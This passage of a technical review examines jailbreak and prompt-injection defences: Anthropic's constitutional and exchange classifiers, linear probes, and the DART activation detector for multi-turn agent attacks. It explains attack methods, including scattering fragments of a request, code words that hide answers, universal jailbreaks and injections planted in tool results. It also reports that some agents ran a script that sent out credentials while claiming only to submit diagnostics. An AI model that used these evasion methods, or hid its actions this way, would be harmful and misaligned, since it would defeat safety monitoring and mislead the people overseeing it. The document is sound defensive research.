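Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the assessments in TRACE's training data, and Miah and colleagues had two trained graduate students independently assess 200 of the conversations. The students' agreement on whether to answer, answer cautiously or decline, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.92 with each other and 0.81 and 0.82 with Claude. Each assessment covered a conversation up to a particular user message, which suggests people can agree on decisions about single turns if they have detailed instructions. However, the sample included 75 harmless conversations, which were probably easy to classify, and the students didn't have to decide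 whether technical information was complete. MTID's closure labels have had no comparable human check.

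## Constitutional Classifiers++: judging each answer together with its conversation

TurnGate holds back each answer until the model has finished writing it. Most chatbots display an answer while the model is still writing, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wanted detectors that would let its chatbot keep doing so. Its classifiers score an answer as it appears and can stop it partway. In the published tests, their only purpose is to keep users from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

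### One classifier for questions, another for answers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) presented the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and restricted kinds of content, and had a language model generate training examples for each kind. Anthropic can cover a new danger by changing the list and retraining the classifiers.

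An input classifier checked the user's text before the model answered. An output classifier then scored the answer alone, token by token, and stopped the answer if the score exceeded a threshold. Sharma and colleagues expected some users to agree on a code with the model, so they trained the input classifier to block attempts to set one up.

Anthropic paid people to attack a prototype by looking for a *universal jailbreak*, one strategy that gets detailed answers to most questions in a field. In an estimated 4,720 hours, no attack got the model to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unrestricted model. But the prototype was unusable because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website. A more practical version, aimed at chemical weapons, cut the success rate of machine-generated jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. It refused an extra 0.38% of conversations,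 or 19 in a sample of 5,000, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. A participant in Anthropic's bounty program eventually found a universal jailbreak, according to the company's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

### Scattered requests and disguised answers

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked this design further and found two weaknesses. In a *reconstruction attack*, the user scatters fragments of a harmful request through a harmless text and has the model put them back together. The input classifier may not flag the message. In an *output obfuscation attack*, the user has the model disguise its answer. A classifier that sees only the answer can undo some disguises, such as a standard encoding, but others can be understood only by also reading the user's message.

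Suppose a user tells the office assistant to refer to Sam's new employer as "the bakery". The answer "He starts at the bakery in May" reveals Sam's plans, but anyone who reads only the answer will think he is going to work at a bakery.

Disguises also make the model perform worse. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. It scored 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that combined fragments with disguised answers, where guessing would give about 25%. Cunningham and colleagues are worried by the gap between the two attacks because it suggests that attackers can find disguises that reduce the model's performance less.

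### Reading the answer in context

Constitutional Classifiers++ replaces both classifiers with a single *exchange classifier*. It first judges the user's prompt. Then, as the model writes its answer, it evaluates each small batch of tokens together with everything before it. It stores its earlier computations so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every batch.

Judging each answer together with its conversation should help against both attacks. A model that reassembles a scattered request often does so visibly at the start of its answer, in a form that resembles the ciphers the classifier has learned to block. A code word is also easier to recognize when the classifier can see the message that defined it. Cunningham and colleagues didn't need to train a new classifier, because their existing input classifier, a fine-tuned version of the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, worked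 well on whole exchanges.

Checking an answer as it appears can stop it too late, a problem TurnGate avoids. If the classifier stops the answer in the third paragraph, the user has already read the first two, and one of them may contain the fact that brings the conversation to its closure turn. The surrounding software also has to stop sending text once the classifier flags the answer. In the 2025 tests, one apparent universal jailbreak turned out to be a bug that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag.

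### What two vulnerabilities can prove

Anthropic paid people to attack the old and new systems by trying to get them to answer eight CBRN questions. Language models graded each answer by counting how many key points it shared with a list based on an unrestricted model's answers. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of the eight questions that scored at least half as high as the unrestricted model's.

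The attackers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old system (1.9 per 100,000) and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier (0.9 per 100,000). Four of the attacks on the old system got answers to all eight questions at that level, and their discoverers reported spending 27 hours on average. One attack on the exchange classifier did the same, after 100 hours.

The exchange classifier received about a quarter of the queries. If both systems were equally vulnerable and the 15 vulnerabilities fell among the queries at random, the exchange classifier would have had two or fewer of them about 25% of the time. So this comparison alone is weak evidence that the new system is better.

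The old system also protected a different model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, while the new one protected Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues don't expect this to matter much, since the earlier study found that a system's robustness depends mainly on its classifiers. The difference in classifier size seems harder to dismiss. The old output classifier was a smaller model than Haiku, while the exchange classifier used Haiku for both prompts and answers. Some of the improvement could therefore come from using a more capable model to read the answers, regardless of the added context. Testing a Haiku-sized classifier on the answers alone would have separated the two effects, but they didn't report such a test.

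### A cheap check before an expensive one

The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues built a two-stage cascade. A small classifier checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which makes the decision. False alarms in the first stage use some extra compute but don't interrupt the user, so many of them are acceptable.

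The first stage uses about a third as much compute per exchange as the second. It checks everything and escalates about 10% of traffic, so the cascade averages 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute of running the second stage on every exchange. The first stage accounts for 77% of that. Together with newer models and more efficient software, the cascade reduced compute by a factor of 5.4 relative to the original exchange classifier. The updated second-stage model alone would have reduced it by a factor of three.

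The second stage can't catch an attack that the first one lets through. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier internal tests, which is reassuring for similar attacks.

Bounty participants found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, and none of their attacks got the model to answer all eight questions. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert attackers outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for this system, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

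### Probes that score each token

Since the first stage accounted for most of the cost, Cunningham and colleagues looked for something cheaper to put there. The chat model already computes hidden states for every token. A *linear probe* reuses them by multiplying each number by a learned weight and adding up the results:

*z*ₜ = *W* · ψₜ + *b*

Here ψₜ is the list of hidden states from all the model's layers at token *t*, and *W* and *b* are learned. A positive score *z*ₜ means the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful is above 50%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a large open model from Google would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

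Scores for single tokens are noisy, and in a live chat one false spike would be enough to cut off an answer. During training, the probe therefore averages the last *M* scores:

*z̄*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋*ᴍ*₊₁) / *M*

With *M* = 16, one token that scores 8 after fifteen that score −2 gives an average of (8 − 30)/16 ≈ −1.4. Four such tokens in a row raise the average to (32 − 24)/16 = 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues got the best results with a window of about 16 tokens. Much longer windows did worse, perhaps because harmless tokens dilute the signal. In live use, the probe keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

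### Letting a harmless beginning be harmless

Training a detector to judge unfinished text is also difficult because each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe must produce a score at every token. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless questions about chemistry, and only one goes on to something dangerous. Ordinary training would label the shared beginning harmful in one case and harmless in the other. At best, the probe would learn to give that beginning a 50% probability of being harmful, although nothing in it is.

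Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting the errors:

*L* = Σ *w*ₜ × *E*ₜ, where *w*ₜ = exp(*z̄*ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(*z̄*ₛ/τ)

The error at token *t*, *E*ₜ, is −log *p*ₜ if the exchange is harmful and −log(1 − *p*ₜ) if it is harmless, where *p*ₜ is the probability of harm that corresponds to *z̄*ₜ. The second sum runs over all scored tokens *s*, so the weights add up to 1. τ controls how much extra weight high-scoring tokens get, and Cunningham and colleagues used τ = 1.

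The effect is easiest to see with only three positions:

| Smoothed scores | Correct label | Error with equal weights | Error with these weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4, −4, 3 | harmful | 2.7 | 0.06 |
| −4, −4, −4 | harmful | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| −4, −4, 3 | harmless | 1.0 | 3.0 |

In the first row, the probe's score is low at the beginning and rises at the end. Equal weights would produce a large penalty for the first two scores, but here the penalty is almost zero. If the score stays low throughout a harmful exchange, the probe receives the full penalty. A single confident alarm in a harmless exchange also brings a large penalty, which makes sense because one alarm ends the answer.

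When harm depends on context, the early part of the conversation is often harmless. The weighted loss allows a probe to flag the exchange only once the context changes the meaning of what follows. The loss also needs only one label per exchange, whereas training TurnGate required a person or model to mark the decisive turn.

The evidence for this advantage is indirect. Cunningham and colleagues tested probes on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from attackers whose attempts they hadn't used in training. Smoothing and weighting each lowered the attack success rate, and using both lowered it further. The combination also did better than two versions of a loss based on the highest score so far, which Sharma and colleagues had used for a similar purpose. But they didn't measure how soon after the first harmful passage the probe flagged the exchange, and they didn't report separate results for attacks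 spread over several turns.

The best probe missed about 1.4% of the recorded attacks, nearly matching a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. Combining the two worked better than either alone, apparently because they make different mistakes. Their scores on attacks agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

### The finished system

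In the final version, the probe scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku 4.5 classifier. The decision then rests on both scores:

*z* = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the combined score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25. With a threshold of 0, the answer would continue despite the probe's positive score.

This system costs about one fortieth as much as the original exchange classifier. Anthropic puts the added computing at roughly 1% if the system guarded Claude Opus 4. The table compares all four versions, with the cost of the old pair set at 100:

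| System | Guarded model | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries by attackers | Cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

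Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, and no attack got the system to answer all eight questions with even half the detail of an unrestricted model.

One vulnerability is again too few to rank the final system above the other two that read answers in context. Pooling those three systems gives a firmer comparison with the old one. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, while the old system had 13 in 695,000. If all the systems were equally vulnerable, the old one would have had 13 or more of the 21 vulnerabilities less than 5% of the time. But the pooled figures mix different conditions. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, changed the rewards and gave attackers sample questions with grading lists, which may have made the attackers more efficient.

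### How low is 0.05%?

From December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026, Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It flagged 0.05% of queries. Some of those may have been real attempts to get dangerous information, so the false positive rate is at most 0.05%. By comparison, DeepContext flagged about 3.5% of the harmless conversations in its test.

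The 0.05% refusal rate is per query, so if each query carried the same independent risk, about 1% of 20-query conversations would include a refusal. The system also covers a narrow subject, which makes the rate look better than it would in a broader setting, and the overall rate doesn't show how often the system interrupts people who work near that subject. Nobody knows how many attacks the traffic contained, so the catch rate in production is unknown.

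Anthropic describes the final system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the first generation's 0.38%. But the 0.38% was the increase in refused conversations under a chemical weapons constitution. When Cunningham and colleagues put their own version of the old design into production, it refused 0.073% of queries. The final system refuses about a third less than that, but slightly more than the two intermediate systems. The probe mainly reduced the compute required.

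### Misuse by users, not planted instructions

When it first activated these protections, with Claude Opus 4, Anthropic described them as narrowly focused on certain CBRN tasks. In all these tests, the attacker is the user. An instruction hidden in a document that makes Gemini save a false memory has nothing to do with weapons, and neither does Sam's job search. Training on this constitution would therefore not teach a classifier to flag either one, even if it read the whole conversation.

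A company could use the same method to train an exchange classifier on a constitution about private data or unauthorized tool calls. The classifier would still have to decide whose instruction the model was following, which is a different question from whether an answer contains dangerous chemistry. Cunningham and colleagues' results don't show how well it would work.

An exchange classifier also can't connect questions from separate conversations. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic considered it unlikely that someone could get substantial help with weapons through seemingly benign questions, because it designs the classifiers to limit such tactics. It gave no measurements to support this judgment.

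### From the paper to Anthropic's products

According to the same risk report, real-time classifiers based on this line of work guarded Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. Less capable models, including Haiku 4.5, didn't have this level of protection. Anthropic also exempted some vetted customers, including a life sciences company with up to 10,000 exemptions. Anthropic knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak for the guarded models. Its bounty program and outside testers had found some privately, and Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent, though the fixes took longer than it had hoped.

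In June 2026 Anthropic released a much more capable model, Claude Fable 5, with broader classifiers that also cover cybersecurity. When a classifier raises an alarm, a less capable Claude model answers instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that this happened in less than 5% of sessions and acknowledged that some of the requests were harmless. The figure isn't directly comparable with 0.05% of queries, but it illustrates how much a low false alarm rate can depend on the classifiers covering only a narrow subject.

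Anthropic at first blocked almost all biology questions on Fable 5. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company later rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%. Questions about lab results or symptoms should now mostly get through, while questions about virology and toxicology research still go to the weaker model. Anthropic doesn't say there whether a probe still screens the traffic first.

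It has also had to respond to new attacks. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that a new classifier blocks, in over 99% of cases, the jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) said that strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards made it possible to offer the latest version of Fable to everyone.

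A classifier protects only the traffic that passes through it. In September 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that contractors' chats had gone without the biology classifiers for eleven months. The article was based on Anthropic's August risk report.

Anthropic later built an automated attacker and compared it with people in the bounties it ran from April to September 2026, using the same eight questions and three generations of its biological weapons classifiers. In an October update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company reported that the program beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier and tied in the other. The program needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties ran for weeks to months. Anthropic hasn't said whether any one automated attack got answers to all eight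 questions. But if a program can outdo the best participant in two days, the 1,700 hours of mostly unsuccessful human effort are less reassuring than they seemed in January.

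## DART: reading an agent's internal states as its context grows

Anthropic's probe scores the tokens of a chatbot's answer as the model writes it. An agent with tools can do harm before it answers, by running a command or sending a file, and each step may be permissible on its own. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector called DART (Detect, Attribute and Remind over representation Transitions). Like Anthropic's probe, DART uses the model's hidden states, but it measures how they change whenever something new enters the agent's context. It raises an alarm, identifies the piece of context that contributed most to the alarm, and adds a warning to the conversation.

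### Adding up the movements

DART divides the agent's context into segments. Each segment is a user message, a tool result, a document or a stored memory, together with whatever the agent wrote since the previous segment. After each one, DART takes the hidden state of the last token at a fixed layer of the model. If *h*ᵢ is the state before segment *i* and *h*ᵢ₊₁ the state after it, the movement is

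δᵢ = *h*ᵢ₊₁ − *h*ᵢ.

The starting point, *h*₀, is the state after the operator's instructions alone.

To find an "unsafe" direction, Wang and colleagues averaged the movements from attacks and subtracted the average movement from harmless conversations. A segment's score is the distance it moved the hidden state along this direction, *u*, and DART raises an alarm when the sum of the scores exceeds a threshold:

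*r*ᵢ = δᵢ · *u*

*A*ₜ = *r*₀ + *r*₁ + … + *r*ₜ

Every state between the first and the last appears in this sum twice, once added and once subtracted. For three segments, (*h*₁ − *h*₀) + (*h*₂ − *h*₁) + (*h*₃ − *h*₂) = *h*₃ − *h*₀. In general,

*A*ₜ = (*h*ₜ₊₁ − *h*₀) · *u*,

which is the total displacement from the start.

Suppose the threshold is 1 and the three steps of an attack score 0.3, 0.4 and 0.35. Each score is well below the threshold, but DART adds them up. The total is 0.7 after the second step and 1.05 after the third, when DART raises an alarm. A long harmless conversation would also raise an alarm, because 25 steps scoring 0.05 each add up to 1.25.

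Unlike DeepContext, DART has no memory of its own. If the operator's instructions never change, *h*₀ · *u* in the formula is constant and the sum depends only on the newest hidden state, so DART can use information from earlier turns only if that state retains it. DART is therefore close to an ordinary linear probe, and differs mainly in that its direction comes from movements instead of states. On AgentDojo task types left out of the fitting, scoring movements gave an average ROC-AUC of 0.925, compared with 0.884 for scoring states.

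### Removing the harmless drift

In ASEval, one of the two main benchmarks, the sum drifted downward instead, because harmless segments had negative scores on average. Suppose each harmless segment scores −0.2 and an injection scores 0.8. After five harmless segments the sum is −1, and the injection raises it only to −0.2, the same value as after the first segment. The sum never approaches the threshold. With the uncorrected direction, DART flagged four of 40 attacks on the model Qwen3-32B, and all four alarms came before the injection arrived.

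Wang and colleagues correct the direction in two steps. They first make the average harmless movement score zero. If *w* is the uncorrected direction and *d* is the direction of the average harmless movement, scaled to length 1, the corrected direction is

*u* = *w* − (*w* · *d*) *d*.

In two dimensions, suppose *w* is (0.6, 0.8) and the average harmless movement is (0.1, 0). That movement scores 0.06, so 25 of them add up to 1.5. Here *d* is (1, 0), so the correction changes *w* to (0, 0.8), and rescaling makes it (0, 1). The average harmless movement now scores 0, while an attack step of (0.2, 0.5) scores 0.5, down from 0.52.

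Individual harmless conversations still vary around the average, and some of them wander far enough to cross the threshold. The second step therefore removes the directions in which harmless movements vary most. The table shows the effect on ASEval with Qwen3-8B:

| Directions removed | ROC-AUC | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.712 | 33% | 0% |
| 1 (the average only) | 0.750 | 45% | 20% |
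| 2 | 0.912 | 72% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.929 | 75% | 10% |
| 8 | 0.966 | 65% | 0% |
| 16 | 0.958 | 78% | 0% |

The average harmless movement mostly reflects how far along the conversation is. The next few directions separate tool results from user messages, and one tool from another. Segment length explains little of the average movement or these directions. DART therefore subtracts the ordinary structure of tool use.

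A similar correction weakened GradSafe, apparently by removing part of the attack signal, but that doesn't seem to have happened with DART. On Qwen3-8B, the ROC-AUC for single injected segments fell only slightly, from 0.697 to 0.685, while the ROC-AUC for whole conversations rose from 0.712 to 0.958.

### From an alarm to a reminder

DART adds up a separate score for each segment, so it can also identify the segment with the highest score. On ASEval, that segment was an injected one 78% to 83% of the time for five of six models, compared with 22% to 30% for a random pick.

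DART then appends a reminder to the context, without deleting anything, and has the agent reconsider its next action. For multi-turn attacks, the reminder includes a quote of the segment, a warning that the requests are building toward an unsafe outcome, and an instruction to decline both that step and the wider task.

Naming the segment in the warning had only a small effect. In a test on four models, attacks succeeded 50% of the time when the warning named no segment and 44% when it named one. Quoting a segment helped the three larger models but hurt the smallest, Qwen3-8B.

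Wang and colleagues also tried pushing the hidden state back along the unsafe direction while the model was writing. At the best setting on Qwen3-14B, this stopped the injected action and kept the user's task going in 68% of cases, compared with 52% for a reminder. But it worked only within a narrow range of layers and strengths that they had to find by hand. It also leaves nothing in the transcript for an operator to review, whereas a reminder shows which text caused the alarm.

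### Two benchmarks

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) introduced MT-AgentRisk in *Unsafer in Many Turns*. They took 365 harmful requests for agents with tools such as a terminal, browser or database, and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to turn each one into a series of ordinary-looking requests. The series average 3.19 turns, and every turn advances the harm. Splitting the requests this way raised attack success by an average of 16 percentage points across the models tested.

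ASEval, by Ma, Du and colleagues (2026), starts with harmless multi-turn tasks and inserts adversarial content into user messages or tool outputs. In DART's test, conversations averaged 6.7 segments, of which 1.8 were injected. Ma and colleagues found that two general safety classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, caught only 2.7% to 17.8% of the harmful runs.

For each benchmark, Wang and colleagues used 30 attacks and 30 harmless conversations to fit the direction, another 40 conversations to set the threshold, and 40 of each kind to test it. They set the threshold so that about 10% of harmless conversations should exceed it. The table compares DART before and after the drift correction:

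| Model | Caught on ASEval, before | Caught on ASEval, after | Harmless flagged on MT-AgentRisk, before | Harmless flagged on MT-AgentRisk, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33% | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 75% | 12% | 5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7% | 75% | 15% | 5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12% | 85% | 35% | 17% |
| Mistral-24B | 40% | 60% | 28% | 28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 10% | 78% | 30% | 17% |

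On MT-AgentRisk, DART caught every attack on every model, with or without the correction. Attack success fell from 84% to 25% on average. The false positive rate averaged 12%, and the share of harmless conversations that ended without a refusal fell from 93% to 85%. Mistral-24B had the most false alarms and the largest drop in that share, from 97.5% to 75%. If one conversation in a thousand were an attack, about one alarm in 120 would be correct. The only direct effect of a false alarm is to add a reminder that tells the agent to refuse.

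On ASEval, attack success fell from 97% to 52%. DART flagged none of the harmless conversations, and the share that ended without a refusal stayed at 97%. The absence of false alarms is limited evidence, though, because there were only 40 harmless conversations per model. A detector with a true false positive rate of 7% would flag none of 40 about 5% of the time.

The timing of the alarms is another reason to doubt the false-alarm figure of zero. After the correction, 84% to 87% of the flagged attacks crossed the threshold at or after the first injection. On a model with 31 alarms, such as Qwen3-8B, four or five therefore came while the conversation was still harmless. An attacked conversation should look much like its harmless counterpart until the first injection, yet none of the counterparts raised an alarm.

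DART detected every attack in MT-AgentRisk, so the attacks that still succeeded did so despite the reminder. On Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, about half of the attacks succeeded. Wang and colleagues also attribute the remaining failures on ASEval to the reminder, but that can only be part of the explanation. DART missed about a quarter of the ASEval attacks, which would account for nearly half of the 52% that succeeded.

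### What counts as a successful attack

Wang and colleagues calculate these success rates using an unusual definition, counting an attack as successful if the agent's final response isn't a refusal. Ma and colleagues, who built ASEval, warn against judging agents by their replies, because an agent can refuse in words and still run the dangerous command. In one of their cases, ten of eleven agents ran a script built up over several turns of user requests. The script sent credentials to an outside server, and the agent replied only that it had submitted some diagnostics.

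The definition can also be too strict. If an agent ignores an injection and finishes the user's original task, the attack counts as a success because the agent didn't refuse. This probably explains much of the 97% attack success rate on ASEval without a defense. The paper also reports 97% utility on harmless conversations without a defense, but both figures measure only how often the agent didn't refuse.

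Ma and colleagues judged the agents' actions instead. Across eleven models, agents carried out the intended harm in at least one of three runs in 22.9% of cases with standard injections and 47.4% of cases with injections designed for agents. Their models were mostly larger than the six in DART's test, and their weakest reached 77.7%, so it is uncertain how often DART's agents would carry out the harm without a reminder. The fall from 97% to 52% shows that agents refused more often after a reminder, but it doesn't measure how many harmful actions the reminder prevented.

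Refusal is a better measure on MT-AgentRisk, where the whole conversation serves the attack, so the agent should decline. Even there, the agent may have carried out some of the steps before declining.

### Comparison with ToolShield

Li and colleagues published a defense, ToolShield, along with MT-AgentRisk. When an operator adds a new tool, the agent reads its documentation, thinks of harmful uses, tries them in a sandbox and writes down what it learned. These notes stay in its context during every conversation. In their tests, ToolShield lowered the attack success rate by 30 percentage points on average. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate fell from 72% to 22%, and the agent refused none of 170 harmless tasks.

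Wang and colleagues reran ToolShield on their six models, using the published lessons. Attack success fell from 84% to 55%, so they seem to have given it a fair test. With DART, attack success was 25%, and DART did better than ToolShield on every model. If the two defenses were equally good, DART would have a 1 in 64 chance of winning all six comparisons. But that figure assumes the comparisons are independent, and four of the six models belong to the Qwen3 family.

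ToolShield avoided refusals in slightly more harmless conversations, 91% against 85%. It also needs no access to hidden states, so an operator can use it with a closed model such as Claude. Li and colleagues got their lowest attack success rate by combining ToolShield with a separate guardrail model. Combining it with DART might help too, since ToolShield gives the agent general lessons and DART warns it about a specific suspicious step.

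### Injections in a single tool result

DART needs no changes to detect an attack that arrives all at once, because one large movement can cross the threshold by itself. Wang and colleagues tested this on InjecAgent, a benchmark of instructions planted in tool results, and on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. On InjecAgent, DART caught every successful attack on all six models and flagged 0% to 20% of harmless runs. On the Slack tasks, it caught 70% of successful attacks on average, ranging from 25% on Llama-3.1-8B to 100% on Qwen3-32B. Its false positive rate on those tasks was 14%.

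The reminder cut average attack success on the Slack tasks from 32% to 14%, but it sometimes raised attack success on the two smallest models. For InjecAgent's data-stealing attacks, success rose from 33% to 87% on Qwen3-8B and from 7% to 38% on Llama-3.1-8B. The reminder quotes the planted instruction as something not to do, and these models apparently followed the quotation as if it were a new request.

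The reminder was less reliable than replacing the suspicious tool result with a note that the system had withheld it. Withholding the result kept attack success at or below 9% in every case tested, including those where the reminder backfired. But on five of six models, agents finished fewer of the users' tasks than with the reminder. Operators can try the reminder on recorded attacks to find out in advance which response suits their model. Withholding doesn't work for MT-AgentRisk, because the suspicious segment is one of the user's own requests and the remaining turns still contain the rest of the attack.

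Hand-written rules stopped attacks better on the Slack tasks. AgentSpec, which checks each tool call against a list of what the agent may do, stopped every attack on all six models. But it also blocked so many legitimate actions that only 40% of harmless tasks could still be completed on Llama-3.1-8B and 10% on Mistral-24B. On MT-AgentRisk it never blocked anything, because no single call broke a rule.

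### Detecting an instruction or detecting harm

A further experiment shows what the direction for injections responds to. Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B matched contexts that differed in the added text:

| Added text | Average score | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | −14.5 | 0% |
| A long harmless passage without instructions | −7.3 | 0% |
| A harmless instruction presented like an attack | 8.6 | 98% |
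| A malicious instruction | 21.5 | 100% |

Length alone didn't cause alarms, but a harmless instruction did almost as often as a malicious one. At this threshold, the score mostly indicates that the context contains an out-of-place instruction. The hidden states also hold some information about harm. When the researchers varied the goal but not the presentation, they could still separate malicious goals from harmless ones that had similar side effects, with a score of 0.89.

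Such a detector might raise the same alarm about the electricity bill's instruction to transfer money whether the user had asked for a summary or a payment. CAD and AgentWatcher receive the user's request and can compare the instruction with it. In DART, the request can affect the result only through the model's hidden states, and nobody has tested whether that effect is large enough to distinguish the two cases.

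DART also has little signal to use when the agent makes an unsafe choice by itself, such as sharing a confidential file unprompted. On Agent-SafetyBench, a benchmark of such cases, ROC-AUC was at most 0.65 to 0.71 for the more capable models, even with a newly fitted direction. No foreign text enters the context in these cases, and the unsafe tool call produces a hidden state much like that of an ordinary one.

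### Conversations without tools

To test ordinary chat, Wang and colleagues used 600 conversations, averaging five user turns, from ActorAttack, a method that approaches a harmful goal through questions about people, organizations or events connected with it. The harmless conversations cover the same topics as the harmful ones. The average harmless movement was already positive on the models they checked, so they used the uncorrected direction.

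On five of the six models, DART caught 92% to 100% of the successful attacks. On Qwen3-30B-A3B it caught only 14%, although that model had the highest catch rate on ASEval. The average catch rate was 84%, with a false positive rate of 11%. Attack success fell from 95% to 54%, while the share of harmless conversations without a refusal fell from 94% to 90%. In a comparable test on the full MT-AgentRisk set, also without the correction, attack success fell from 92% to 29%. The reminder was therefore less effective in chat, even on models where detection worked well.

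### Different attacks, different directions

The geometry study by Husieva and Alvarez gives reasons to doubt that there is a single unsafe direction. They computed directions in much the same way, by subtracting the average hidden state for harmless goals from the average for harmful ones. They did this separately for Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming, an attack in which several models plan a strategy and carry it out. They used 100 pairs of training goals on matching topics so that each direction would reflect harm and not the subject of the conversation.

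A direction generally worked best on the attack method it came from. The directions for Crescendo and ActorAttack were somewhat similar, while X-Teaming's was closer to perpendicular to both, even though all three methods elicited harmful answers at comparable rates. A detector fitted to earlier attacks might therefore be much weaker against a new method.

DART's tests don't settle this, because each direction was tested on the same benchmark it was fitted on. The evidence is better for planted instructions. Directions fitted on three of AgentDojo's four kinds of tasks usually worked on the fourth, and a direction fitted to one style of injection detected another style with 96% accuracy. We don't yet know whether a direction fitted on MT-AgentRisk would detect a multi-turn attack that was constructed differently.

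The geometry study supports DART in another respect, because separation was easier in later turns, as expected if movements in an unsafe direction accumulate. Husieva and Alvarez also found that the direction for harmful goals had little in common with the direction that distinguished successful attacks from failed ones. A model may therefore comply even when its hidden states indicate harm, in which case an outside monitor can use information that the model isn't acting on. However, the study is correlational, because the researchers didn't alter the hidden states to see whether the attacks' success changed.

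The same gap between information and action also motivates AGRI, a related method from *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026). A probe checks whether the agent has encountered an injection, and an alarm inserts a warning at the start of the agent's reasoning instead of at the end of its context.

An earlier Microsoft study, *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025), seems to suggest the opposite. The researchers trained classifiers on the hidden states of single harmful and harmless exchanges, then applied them to the final answers of five successful Crescendo attacks. The classifiers labeled fewer words of the same harmful answer as harmful when the researchers included more of the earlier conversation.

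The findings may be compatible. Bullwinkel and colleagues looked at the model's answer with classifiers trained on single exchanges, whereas Husieva and Alvarez looked at the attacker's message and got their best results with directions from multi-turn attacks. The hidden states could drift from what a single-turn classifier can detect and still differ from those of harmless conversations. If so, fitting DART on multi-turn data is essential.

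The studies disagree more directly about turn boundaries. Putting the whole conversation into one user message made almost no difference in the Microsoft study, but generally weakened the separation in the geometry study. The Microsoft result is less certain because it comes from only five attacks on two versions of one model.

### Who could use DART

Only someone who runs the model can read its hidden states. A company that rents access to a closed model would have to ask the provider to run DART, or use a detector that works from the record of the agent's actions, such as *DriftNet* (2026).

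For those who run the model, DART adds little delay. On a desktop computer it added 0.14 to 0.56 seconds per step, mostly because it processed the context a second time. Using the hidden states that the agent already computes would cut the added time to about 0.02 milliseconds. A rough reconstruction of a rival method that uses another model to simulate what the agent might do next took 6.7 seconds.

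Fitting DART is the larger burden, because each model needs its own direction and the operator needs recorded attacks and harmless conversations from a similar setting. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) notes that such monitors depend on the internal geometry of one model version, and that researchers have rarely tested them after routine updates. Operators would have to recheck DART, and perhaps refit it, after each update to the agent's model. Even without an update, a threshold meant to flag 10% of harmless conversations flagged between 0% and 28% of them on MT-AgentRisk.

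DART's near-perfect separation on MT-AgentRisk may also partly reflect how the conversations were written. One model wrote all the attacks according to a fixed set of patterns, and the harmless conversations match them in the tools used but not necessarily in style. *DriftNet* cites a study in which probes reached almost perfect scores by relying on incidental differences instead of malicious content. Testing DART on harmless conversations rewritten in the same patterns would help to rule this out.

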